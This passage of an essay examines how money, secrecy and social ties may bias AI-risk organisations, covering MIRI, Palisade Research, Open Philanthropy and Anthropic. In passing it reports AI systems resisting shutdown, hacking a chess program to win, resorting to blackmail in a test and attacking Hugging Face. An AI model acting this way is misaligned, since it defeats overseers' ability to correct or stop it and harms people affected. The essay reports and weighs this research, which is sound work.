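He mostly gave up his old demand for achievements. He thought that MIRI had become better run, but he didn't claim that it had produced the kind of success he had asked for. He now thought that successful people were often too busy to think carefully about questions like AI risk, or had developed habits that suited other work, and he put more trust in long thought about the question. He also counted bringing attention to AI risk as an achievement of effective altruists, though people can also succeed in drawing attention to a false alarm.

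His change of mind therefore answers only part of his 2012 objection. He had objected to a belief in superior *general* rationality. In 2016 he wrote that nobody had clearly put more thought into AI risk than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff, but thinking deeply about one subject doesn't make someone a good judge of others.

Karnofsky's account also risks counting the same evidence twice. He thought better of effective altruists largely because they had noticed AI risk early, and he took AI risk more seriously partly because he thought better of them. The reception of Bostrom's book could justify raising both opinions, but raising one was not a further reason to raise the other. Karnofsky also disclosed that he shared a house with a colleague who had close ties to the community, and he judged that his changing social circle had been a relatively minor influence. He may be right, but few people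 are good at judging how much their friends influence them.

He still thought that the jury was "very much out" on how much effective altruist organisations had accomplished. MIRI's newer work provides little evidence on that question. During its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI told a potential donor that its past projects offered little help in judging its future ones, because it planned to try things unlike anything it had done before.

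Later events have weakened Karnofsky's technical objection more than his complaint about rationality. Muehlhauser had pointed out in 2012 that people would want to build agents because agents are powerful. Even if six careful teams built only tools, he argued, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. By 2016 Karnofsky himself thought that newer training methods might make agents easier to build than tools. AI companies now sell agents, and some of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026. The catastrophe Muehlhauser described has not happened, but the institute was right that people would want to build agents.

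### Short timelines and secret reasons

Karnofsky wanted evidence that outsiders could see. In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, published an essay in which she called short AI timelines a scam and complained that some organisations wouldn't show their evidence.

She argued first that people who want a large sum for a project have to claim that it could soon achieve something big. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that his team would simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union gave the Human Brain Project €1.3 billion, but by 2013 many people already considered it a failure. Japan's government had spent about $400 million on an ambitious AI project in the 1980s, with similar results.

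Both of these projects set out to build something, so they are better evidence about AI companies than about groups that warn about AI. But the same incentive could affect a nonprofit, because a donor will probably feel more urgency about a danger ten years away than one eighty years away.

Taylor's second argument concerned secrecy. She described an organisation that expected human-level AI fairly soon but kept many of its reasons secret in case they helped somebody build it sooner. A colleague called this a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it.

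Scott Alexander objected to the word "scam" because he thought it a poor name for honest reporting of unconsciously biased reasoning. He also thought that Taylor had picked out only the pressures towards short timelines. He could imagine an equally compelling essay on why people were biased towards *long* timelines, and if a clever writer can argue for either bias whatever the truth is, reading such an essay shouldn't change anybody's mind.

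Other readers supplied some of the missing material, pointing out that many AI researchers remembered earlier periods when the field had promised too much and lost its funding, and so saw long timelines as the respectable view. Taylor replied that she couldn't have written an equally compelling essay for the other side without lying, and that courts don't refuse to hear one party's case because the other party could also present one. Her reply is fair, but courts hear both parties before reaching a verdict.

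Alexander suggested that a better test would be to survey AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying, which apparently nobody has done. If many were afraid to admit to long timelines and few were afraid to admit to short ones, Taylor would have a much stronger case.

If her charge is right, people's forecasts should also mostly turn out too early, but that prediction hasn't done well so far. Six years after the essay, one reader who had broadly agreed with it wrote that they had badly underestimated AI's practical effects, and that the people promoting AI in 2019 had been right that it was underrated. The most striking forecast in the essay can't be judged until 2029. Taylor cited a survey in which 73 percent of technology executives expected artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person at most things) within ten years. Even if the executives prove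 correct, that won't show that they reasoned well, because someone who always makes the same forecast, whatever the evidence, will sometimes be right.

Secrecy is a harder problem because there are good reasons for it. Suppose a researcher expects powerful AI soon because she has noticed that two existing techniques would work well together. She can't explain this without telling everyone which techniques to combine. An outsider who hears only that she has a secret reason must judge, with little evidence, how often she would say the same if her reason were bad.

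Readers of the essay proposed two partial solutions. An organisation could publish its full forecast and state roughly how much of it depends on secret reasons. For example, it might give a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040 and say that a third of its case is secret. Outsiders could then check the rest of the case now and score the forecast later, without learning the secret. Alternatively, the organisation could show its secret reasons to someone both it and the doubters trust, as a company shows confidential accounts to an auditor.

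### Whether any evidence could count against MIRI

In November 2025, three founders of Mechanize, a startup that works to speed up AI, accused MIRI of holding a theory that nothing could refute. Their company would gain if people stopped worrying about AI, but readers can check most of their argument.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies can't control which goals their models develop, so a superintelligence would have alien goals and kill everyone in pursuing them. In online material for the book, they list incidents that they think fit this theory. In one, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail. In another, the chatbot Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".

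Barnett and his co-founders replied that these vices are human rather than alien, since Hitler was a human being. They also complained that Yudkowsky and Soares treat good behaviour by AI models as weak evidence because companies train them to seem friendly. By that logic, the critics wrote, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a point about friendly models. If a company has trained a chatbot to say kind things, it will probably say them whatever its goals are, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. But they can't treat bad behaviour as strong evidence and ignore its absence in the same test. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of resorting to blackmail in some test if the theory is true, and a 30 percent chance if it is false. Blackmail would then double the odds in favour of the theory. A model that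 passed the test would have to lower them, by a factor of

0.4 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.57.

The critics call the theory unfalsifiable, but they also write that it would most naturally predict that people would catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone, which almost never happens. If the theory does predict that, it is testable, and the evidence so far counts against it. Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that it makes this prediction, because they expect the danger to come from far more capable AI.

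One defender of the book made the general version of this reply, arguing that some dangers might appear only in very capable systems, so it would be silly to reject a sound argument about the future for lack of present evidence. That is true if the argument is sound, but people who rely on this reply have less chance to discover that their argument is unsound. Karnofsky raised this worry about untested theories in 2012.

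The critics make a stronger point about MIRI's record. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't anticipate language models, or predict that AI this capable would be so easy to make friendly, and then insisted that their theory had always allowed for both. A historian could check this by comparing what MIRI wrote before and after 2020, but the critics themselves give few dated examples.

### Whether MIRI's salaries give it a stake in alarm

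After the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the argument soon shifted from evidence to money. One reader accused the founders of Mechanize of motivated reasoning. Another replied that the accusation applied equally to MIRI, which was paying Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000. If they announced that the risk of extinction was very low, donations would probably stop and both men would lose their jobs.

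The figures are accurate. Yudkowsky was paid $573,477 in 2023 and $599,970 in 2024, according to Civic Intelligence's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a page of data from tax filings. The site's *Nate Soares* and *Malo Bourgon* pages list 2024 pay of $236,614 for Soares and $241,531 for Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive. Give Freely, an unofficial website, puts Yudkowsky's 2022 pay at $188,233, which means it roughly tripled the next year. At least three MIRI employees earned more than he did in 2022.

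A former MIRI intern defended the salaries by comparing them with others in the industry. By his account, OpenAI was offering new safety researchers between $310,000 and $460,000, plus shares probably worth about $500,000. Soares had been an engineer at Microsoft and Google, so he could presumably earn more by going back to industry. If Mechanize succeeded, on the other hand, Barnett would probably become a billionaire. (The intern also said that he had been unproductive at MIRI and had earned nearly as much as Soares, which a critic took as a sign of how lucrative warnings of doom had become.)

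The comparison works well for Soares, but it helps only people an AI company would hire. Some readers thought Yudkowsky could easily earn as much by working elsewhere as a writer, while his accuser thought his experience was of little use outside his current work. If the accuser is right, Yudkowsky has more at stake than Soares because he would find it harder to match his income elsewhere.

MIRI's accounts suggest that warning of catastrophe is not a good way to make money. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* reports revenue of $1.53 million in 2024 and expenses of $6.51 million. Yudkowsky's pay alone equalled nearly two-fifths of that revenue. MIRI drew on its savings to cover the shortfall, and its *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) shows that net assets fell from $19.7 million to $15.2 million over the year. However, those savings had come from earlier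 donors, and large new donations followed a year or so later.

Yudkowsky joined the discussion and said that somebody had once given him cryptocurrency, separately from his salary, partly so that he would have enough savings to change his mind freely. He also said that he had already sharply changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he decided that making AI safe might be a problem, and said so to the institute's main funder, who had been paying it to build AI as fast as possible. Later, he concluded that safety research wouldn't finish in time, and MIRI turned to public warnings.

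This is good evidence that he will risk annoying donors, but both times he became more alarmed. His doubters want to know whether he would tell donors that the danger had passed, and that situation hasn't arisen.

Barnett called the idea that money had meaningfully influenced Yudkowsky's views "very weak". He admitted that the same suspicion was more plausible in his own case, because he stood to gain far more, but denied that money had swayed him. He said he had been arguing against AI risk in public since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company. He thought friends and colleagues influence people's opinions much more than money does. Another reader replied that Barnett could still be deceiving himself, although his history showed that he wasn't deceiving the public.

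The dates help a little in judging whether MIRI's pay produced Yudkowsky's views. If it had, the pay should have come first, but his accuser thought he had formed his main views by about 2005. Across the nine tax returns before 2023, he earned an average of about $138,000, which is comfortable but much less than he earns now. So the large salary can't explain why he adopted his views, though it could make them harder to abandon. The rise came soon after MIRI turned to public warnings, which may look suspicious, but one coincidence doesn't prove much. Asking former MIRI employees whether they became calmer after leaving would be more useful, though some may have left because they were already calmer.

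### Whether Palisade's results are predictable

A nonprofit's choice of experiments may matter more than its salaries, though salaries are easier to see from outside. The nonprofit Palisade Research studies the capabilities of AI systems to understand the risk of losing control of them. In 2025 it reported that some AI agents resisted being switched off even when told to allow it, and that some cheated at chess by hacking the program they were playing on. Major newspapers covered the results, and Palisade cites that coverage when it asks for donations.

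A critic complained that people could roughly guess Palisade's results by asking what evidence would support its views. He thought it fair to call this advocacy, or perhaps "motivated research". Palisade does try to persuade people. To make its videos more effective, its staff have held sessions with members of the public to find out what kinds of evidence surprise them.

One of the researchers replied that having an opinion is different from deciding the conclusion in advance. A group that believed cigarettes cause cancer would want to prove it, and outsiders could guess what its studies would find, but a good group would still use sound methods and report results that contradicted its belief. He added that Palisade doesn't think current models pose a serious risk of escaping human control, which a pure propagandist would be unlikely to volunteer.

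He also said he often couldn't predict the results. He had expected a model to edit the file recording the chess position if it had no other way to win. But he couldn't predict which models would do it, and some found methods he hadn't thought of, such as trying to replace their opponent or using their own copy of a strong chess program to choose moves.

The critic's claim was easy to test. Before Palisade's next experiment, he and some AI researchers who don't share Palisade's views could write down what they expected it to report. Neither side seems to have tried this. A correct guess by the critic wouldn't be enough to show bias, because a group with correct opinions will also get predictable results.

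Palisade reported that AI agents would hack a chess program to win, and the following year OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The attack suggests that Palisade was studying a sensible question, though it doesn't show what more capable systems would do.

What Palisade's experiments can show matters more. The researcher described them as existence proofs, which show that a behaviour can happen. To judge how common it is, a reader would also need to know how many other situations the researchers tried. Palisade does sometimes report details that make its results less frightening. In February 2026, it described a robot that resisted being switched off, and said that clear instructions to allow shutdown made this less frequent, though they didn't stop it completely in simulations.

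Palisade also publishes its code and full transcripts for the shutdown and chess experiments, so outsiders can check and repeat them. Outsiders can't check whether Palisade left out any experiments in which the models behaved well, though the critic offered no evidence that it had.

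## The case against the grantmakers

A grantmaker already has its money, so it should find it easier than a nonprofit to change its mind. But critics of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) think it funded so much of the work on AI risk that when people in the field agreed with it, nobody could easily tell whether they had reached the same view independently.

### How a funder comes to hear its own opinion

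The industrial selection that Holman and Bruner described among heart researchers can spread opinions as well as methods. Suppose 100 people apply for grants, and half think powerful AI is decades away while the other half think it is close. If a funder that thinks it is decades away supports 40 percent of the applicants who agree and 20 percent of the others, it will have 20 grantees who share its view and 10 who don't.

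If the next hundred applicants are the grantees' students and colleagues, about two-thirds of them will already agree with the funder. The same habits will then produce a group of grantees in which 80 percent agree, and a third round will raise that to 89 percent. A staff member who visits them will meet many thoughtful people who sincerely share her opinion, although nobody has learned anything about when AI will arrive.

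Applicants can also adapt to a funder's views. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, recalls Open Philanthropy's staff telling him which of its reports represented its thinking, and that MIRI should address those premises if it wanted a grant. By contrast, a former researcher at a Berkeley centre funded by Open Philanthropy describes, in the LessWrong replies, asking a staff member about one of the funder's beliefs. The staff member wouldn't answer, for fear that grantees would fit their work too closely to it. Both accounts rely on memory, and both may be accurate, since they involve different conversations.

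Discretion also leaves rejected applicants guessing. Luke Muehlhauser, who had moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that a refusal does not reveal the funder's reasons. One reader replied that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, had a very limited appetite for grants to right-of-centre groups, and that this gave founders a strong disincentive. The reply concerns politics rather than AI timelines, but it shows how much one couple's preferences can matter in a field with few other donors.

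### A track record made of trust

*Effective Altruism is self-recommending* (Hoffman, 2017) begins with a three-year-old who could earn stickers on a chart for eating vegetables and going to sleep on time. One morning her parent found her covering the whole chart with stickers, apparently expecting praise.

Hoffman, a former GiveWell employee, thought effective altruism was doing the same thing. He called it a confidence game. An organisation wins trust by making promises, then presents that trust as an achievement that justifies more. He compared this with Bernie Madoff's fraud, in which new investors' money paid the supposed profits of earlier ones, though he didn't accuse anyone in the movement of stealing. His history of the movement goes like this:

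1. GiveWell earned a reputation by predicting how much good charities would do per dollar. It checked that they carried out the work, but as far as Hoffman could tell nobody had tested the predictions. It measured its own success by its web traffic and by how much money donors gave on its advice.
2. GiveWell used this reputation to start what became Open Philanthropy, which funded more speculative projects with results that were harder to check.
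3. In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism launched four funds that let ordinary donors hand their decisions to experts. All of the experts worked for GiveWell or Open Philanthropy.

VillageReach, which worked on immunisation in Mozambique, was one of GiveWell's early favourites. GiveWell estimated the charity could save a life for $1,000, and donors gave it more than $2 million. GiveWell later found reasons to doubt the estimate, but still included the $2 million when it reported its own impact. Hoffman thought GiveWell should subtract money sent to a mistaken choice from the total.

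A large donation shows that the donor believed a promise. If the donor had only the promise to go on, the donation gives other people no further reason to believe it, and treating it as one resembles counting the same evidence twice.

Hoffman had also complained that GiveWell stopped following data on malaria cases from a bed net charity. A reader asked why he wouldn't accept GiveWell's explanation that the data was too poor to use. That seems a reasonable question, especially as GiveWell had some evidence for its predictions from the randomised trials it relied on to choose charities. The same reader pointed out that Moskovitz and Tuna could question the staff directly, so they didn't have to rely on reputation.

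Others thought people had trusted GiveWell because they had read its published reasoning and found it good. Hoffman replied that people were often surprised to hear what GiveWell had never checked. A former recruiter for MIRI's secret research programme couldn't judge the research, but had helped because they admired Yudkowsky's essays, and didn't regret it. The recruiter thought good analysis was hard to fake, but agreed that early promise can attract money that people then treat as proof, and that Open Philanthropy should have had to show results before anyone gave it more responsibility.

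Reading someone's analysis is a fair way to judge their skill at that kind of analysis. GiveWell had shown that it could weigh trials of health programmes, but Open Philanthropy was now making a different kind of judgement, about which AI developers to support.

### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

Hoffman's main example was a grant to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), OpenAI would receive $30 million over three years. Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member. By Hoffman's count in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

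OpenAI's founders and backers had already promised it $1 billion, so it hardly needed the money. Open Philanthropy said that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. Hoffman objected that a funder who buys a board seat claims to know better than the people running the organisation, not just better than other donors, as when it picks charities. He saw no results that supported this larger claim.

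According to the disclosures at the end of the grant page, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Elsewhere on the page, Open Philanthropy said it wanted to get close to a leading AI developer and had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors".

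So at least two of the people advising it on which AI developers mattered worked for OpenAI, which got the grant. Their advice may well have been good, since OpenAI became one of the most important AI companies in the world. But most people think well of their employer, so an outsider should have treated their opinion as weak evidence. Hoffman said the personal ties weren't his central objection and wouldn't have worried him if the case for the grant had been clear.

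Somebody asked Karnofsky why the seat hadn't gone to an AI safety specialist such as Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Russell. He said that Open Philanthropy had considered outsiders and that he was consulting such specialists heavily, but he declined to explain the choice.

It is hard to say whether the seat achieved anything. A comment on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* points out that one can rarely establish what difference any board member made. Open Philanthropy's largest early bet on AI safety therefore has no clear result.

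### Yudkowsky's charge that the funder was too calm

Hoffman complained that Open Philanthropy trusted itself too much. In December 2025 Yudkowsky argued that it had also reached the wrong conclusions, and that these had controlled its funding. He cited two of its reports and asked insiders to contradict him if they had evidence.

The first was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, which gave a median date of about 2050 for AI that would transform the world. Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train such an AI, partly by comparing AI systems with human brains and with evolution. She then lowered the estimate for each future year to allow for better methods, and looked for the year when somebody could afford the training.

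A model like this gives its author a lot of freedom. Hernandez and Brown had found that the computing needed for one image-recognition task halved every 16 months, and results from other areas suggested 13 to 36 months. Cotra assumed a halving time of two to three and a half years for several versions of her model. Over a decade, halving the requirement every three years makes it about ten times smaller, while halving it every 16 months makes it about 180 times smaller.

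Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*, put his own numbers into her spreadsheet and got about 2030. Yudkowsky thought this suggested that people started with an intuition and then looked for numbers to fit it. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to their intuitions. If defensible inputs can produce either 2030 or 2050, an analyst's friends and employers could certainly influence the result.

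The second report, by Joe Carlsmith, put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at roughly 5 percent by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, because people hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so their estimate falls as they add steps. For example, a step with a 70 percent chance could be split into two parts, each with a chance of about 84 percent. Someone who cautiously gives each part 75 percent ends up with 56 percent for the whole step instead of 70.

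Yudkowsky described Open Philanthropy's staff as "very earnest people" who hadn't realised how hard it was to keep their beliefs free of "what plays well with our funders and friends". He would accept only evidence from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because after that people could expect powerful AI soon without looking foolish.

Yudkowsky has an interest here, since MIRI had wanted more money from Open Philanthropy than it got. According to one commenter, Open Philanthropy wrote in its account of a grant to MIRI that it could have justified anything from $500,000 to $1.5 million and had picked the lowest figure because of the signal it would send. That would give him a reason for resentment, but it would also support his view that appearances influenced the funder's decisions.

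### What people said in reply

The Berkeley researcher agreed that if Open Philanthropy as a whole had beliefs in 2020, they were roughly a median of 30 years until AI arrives and a 10 percent chance of ruin, but said these made little difference to grants for technical research. Funders mostly want to help in the cases where AI comes soon and is dangerous, because those are the easiest to influence. Even funders who think such cases are unlikely will therefore choose research that would help in them.

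Another commenter thought that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to projects aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk than those figures, and that most of the people working on the grants put the risk higher than Carlsmith did. Neither reply included a count of grants that would let readers check this.

The OpenAI grant is better evidence for the defence. Open Philanthropy justified the grant's size partly by saying that AI safety would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then be extraordinarily important. Karnofsky had written in 2016 that he gave AI risk such high priority partly because he saw at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI in that time. Yudkowsky had said in advance that he wouldn't be impressed by a public statement conceding such a chance. His objection would be fair if Open Philanthropy had only talked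 about the possibility, but it also gave $30 million partly because of it.

Yudkowsky had also blamed effective altruists at Oxford. Toby Ord replied with the results of an exercise he ran in 2017 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Each person drew a probability curve for when AI would match humans, without seeing anyone else's. The eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the middle estimate was 2034. MacAskill admitted that his own timelines had been wrong, but said that he didn't speak for Oxford and that people close to Open Philanthropy mostly expected AI sooner than Cotra had forecast in her report.

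This answers the charge against Oxford fairly well, at least on timelines. (Ord's published estimate of the risk was 10 percent, at the edge of what Yudkowsky was complaining about.) It is a weaker defence of Open Philanthropy, because the institute received Open Philanthropy's grants but didn't control them.

The moderate tone may also have been deliberate. One commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. They took short timelines seriously but demanded secrecy, because they feared others would hear that AI was important and rush to build it without hearing that it was dangerous. If such secrecy was common, the funder's public statements are a poor guide to what its advisers believed. The commenter's account is also hard to check, like the secret reasons for short timelines that Taylor complained about.

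Open Philanthropy did publish a report that pointed to shorter timelines, but it appeared two months after ChatGPT. A cynic could say the funder waited until the opinion was respectable. However, someone who worked on the report said its basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021.

Finally, some people pointed out that nearly everyone had underestimated AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, expected the most expensive AI training run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Cotra's report had predicted runs costing $1 billion by 2025. Yudkowsky suspected that forecasters knew which kind of disagreement Open Philanthropy would welcome. But if they had wanted to please it, they could have moved closer to its view. It is hard to see what they could have predicted that Yudkowsky would have counted against his theory. The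 founders of Mechanize made the same criticism of MIRI's theory.

### Where the forecasts stand now

Yudkowsky treats Cotra's and Carlsmith's conclusions as plainly wrong, but neither has been tested, because AI has not transformed the world or ruined it. Barnett, one of the Mechanize founders, noted that Cotra was predicting something very demanding, namely AI that could make the world economy grow by 20 to 30 percent a year. Barnett expected such AI in about 2045.

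In July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. Experts surveyed that spring by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all desk work, assuming such AI arrives this century. The institute thinks its experts underestimate progress. The two forecasts are for different things, but 2050 is still a date that informed people give.

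Yudkowsky's own forecasts could turn out worse than Cotra's. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by January 2030, and just after ChatGPT appeared he wrote that children conceived then "may have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. He wasn't entirely serious either time. One commenter took the bet and the remark to imply a median of 2028 to 2030, compared with perhaps 2056 for Cotra if she had been asked about AI able to kill everyone and run the economy alone. On this reckoning, Yudkowsky will have done better only if such AI arrives before 2037, which the commenter thought was about 55 percent likely.

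Yudkowsky replied that he had told Cotra that neither of them knew, and that he had called her timelines too long only because people insisted he give a direction. The commenter answered that anyone who repeatedly calls people fools for believing in 2050 is still making a prediction. On a related question, Yudkowsky gave AI a 16 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave it 8 percent. AI did reach it, so the likelihood ratio is 2 in Yudkowsky's favour, which is weak evidence.

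### Too moderate and too alarmed

Yudkowsky compares Open Philanthropy to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship. Someone else is shouting at the passengers to get into the lifeboats, and a few have begun to listen. Then the man in the suit announces that, by his expert analysis, there is a 10 percent chance of the ship sinking as early as next week. The passengers relax, because he sounds much more sensible than the person shouting.

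A defender of Open Philanthropy objected that the funder was also one of the main organisations preparing for an early AI catastrophe, and that without it people might have listened to nobody. Yudkowsky doubted that, and thought that only ChatGPT had changed people's minds. The two sides disagree about what would have happened without Open Philanthropy, which no one can check.

Other critics say the same money made people too frightened. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) traces how effective altruism and the study of existential risk brought several communities together around AI safety. It describes four ways the field develops and spreads its ideas: online communities (including career advice), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student might take career advice from someone in the movement, read forecasts on its forums,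 enter one of its competitions and then write papers that the next student reads. At each stage the student would hear that AI could be catastrophic, mostly from people who had entered the field the same way.

Both charges could be true. Suppose a funder puts the risk at 10 percent and rewards people who find that estimate reasonable. A researcher who started at 50 percent has a reason to sound calmer, which Yudkowsky would notice, and a student who started at 1 percent has a reason to sound more worried, which critics of alarm would notice. Criticism from both directions does not show that the funder is right, because the true risk could be 1 percent or 50 percent.

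If this happened, grantees' estimates should cluster more tightly than those of equally informed people who never applied. A survey could test that if researchers could find enough such people outside the field.

### Living and publishing in a small world

The same few people do much of the funding, research and reviewing in AI safety, and many of them are friends. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives examples, although Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, founded the centre where METR began as a project, and later led safety work at a US government body. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled such ties in good faith.

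Alex Altair, who was choosing members for his research team, told Transformer that taking someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. But a field that hires this way will keep selecting people who already know and accept its arguments.

Researchers can also crowd into the same topics. Many young people in AI safety want to work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Academics who study language models complained that newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods. Two of them, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, wrote that some colleagues had joined in anyway, partly because students needed advisors and funders needed grant recipients.

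Many safety researchers publish first on LessWrong or skip academic journals and conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. In 2023 the AI professor David Krueger listed other reasons researchers had given him, including that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. That is a bad reason, because a stranger is more likely to notice an assumption that colleagues all share.

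The danger is greatest when a result is ambiguous. Researchers quoted by Transformer worried that studies of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, would repeat the mistakes of ape-language research 50 years ago. They thought concerned researchers might be "naturally prone to over-interpret in favour of 'rogue' AI behaviours", particularly because a small, overlapping group of authors had written most of the papers.

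Academic publishing would only partly solve this. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some hand the job to ChatGPT. For years most academics also dismissed AI safety as a fringe subject, so the field's isolation was not entirely its own choice. Computer science depends on money too. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the introduction to the journal issue containing Ahmed's paper argued that a small group of industrialists limits what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. A safety paper would probably benefit most from reviewers who depend on neither the grantmakers nor the AI companies.

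### Records that could settle the argument

Outsiders can already see where Open Philanthropy's money went. In *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, 22tom (2024) spent a few hours with its public database and found $28 million in grants for technical AI safety so far that year. Of that, 68 percent went to testing and benchmarking, and funding for everything else had fallen by about 80 percent since 2022. But the database can't show whether the funder changed its mind, received fewer good applications or turned down people who disagreed with it.

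Internal records from before November 2022 would show much more:

1. *Reasons for grants.* An outsider could add up how much money went to projects that made sense only if AI came within, say, 20 years. If the funder's defenders are right, it should be most of the money.
2. *Rejected applications.* Someone who didn't know the outcomes could sort all the applications by quality and by the timelines they assumed. If Yudkowsky is right, good proposals that assumed short timelines or high risk should have failed more often than equally good ones that didn't.
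3. *Staff forecasts.* Dated private estimates would show whether the people with power over grants agreed with Cotra and Carlsmith, and whether new employees drifted towards the views of their managers.
4. *Drafts of the two reports.* If estimates moved towards a respectable middle after colleagues commented, the comments would show whether they had offered arguments or worried about how the numbers would look.
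5. *Reviews of the OpenAI grant.* Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a deeper one after three. It meant to ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, and the answers would help to show whether it judged its own largest bet as strictly as it judged other people's.

Some of these files contain confidential remarks about applicants, so Coefficient Giving couldn't publish them all. It could let an auditor whom it and Yudkowsky both accept read the files and publish the totals. Both sides would have to agree on the categories before the auditor reads the files, because afterwards it is easy to decide that a grant had been about short timelines.

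## The case against AI companies that call AI dangerous

In October 2026 Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). About three weeks later, investors bought roughly 980 million of its shares. Most people who thought their product might kill everyone would stop making it. Anthropic's leaders continue because they think someone less careful would build it if they stopped.

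### The careful developer's argument

Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models calls the company's position "a calculated bet". The bet has four premises:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whether or not this company does.
2. The world is safer with careful people at the frontier, because they can study the most capable models and show rivals and governments which safeguards work.
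3. This company is more careful than whoever would take its place, and will stay that way.
4. By joining the race, it doesn't hurry the others so much that it cancels the benefit.

Some invented figures show how much depends on the third premise. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent without the company. If it joins, there is a one-in-three chance that it builds the decisive system, with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. The extra competition makes everyone else hurry, so their risk rises to 23 percent. The overall risk is then

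(1/3 × 10) + (2/3 × 23) ≈ 18.7 percent,

and the company has made the world slightly safer. But if its own risk is really 17 percent, the total is 21 percent and it should have stayed out. The company's staff could sincerely call themselves careful in either case.

Anthropic supports the third premise mostly by describing itself, which is not independent evidence. Its founders told prospective shareholders that it was "a deeply values-driven organization", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The prospectus also suggested that Anthropic was best placed to deal with AI risk, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* reports that Dario Amodei said on the day of the listing that the money "only strengthens our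 resolve to do the right thing".

OpenAI began with much the same argument. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop the development of AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. (The email became public years later, when Musk sued.) OpenAI's launch announcement said the world would need a leading institution that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest".

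Five years later, Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI because they doubted that it would develop AI safely. So Anthropic's founders must believe that a company can sincerely start from this argument and still become one that others feel they have to beat. They may have learned from OpenAI's mistakes, but OpenAI's founders also thought they were more careful than others.

A different problem with the first premise is that people can make it true by acting on it. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a critical essay, points out that Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that several other Anthropic founders worked on those models. They now have to keep up in a race they helped start.

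Anthropic's idea of keeping up with its rivals has also changed. In 2022 Amodei said that the company should build models close to the state of the art, because it needed them for safety research, but shouldn't race ahead of other companies. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (an S-1 is the document an American company files before selling shares to the public), Anthropic's core business plan by 2026 was to use AI to build better AI, and it told investors that it would otherwise lose to its rivals.

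### What Anthropic and its staff could lose

*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports that the company has spending commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic would need about 13 years to take in that much.

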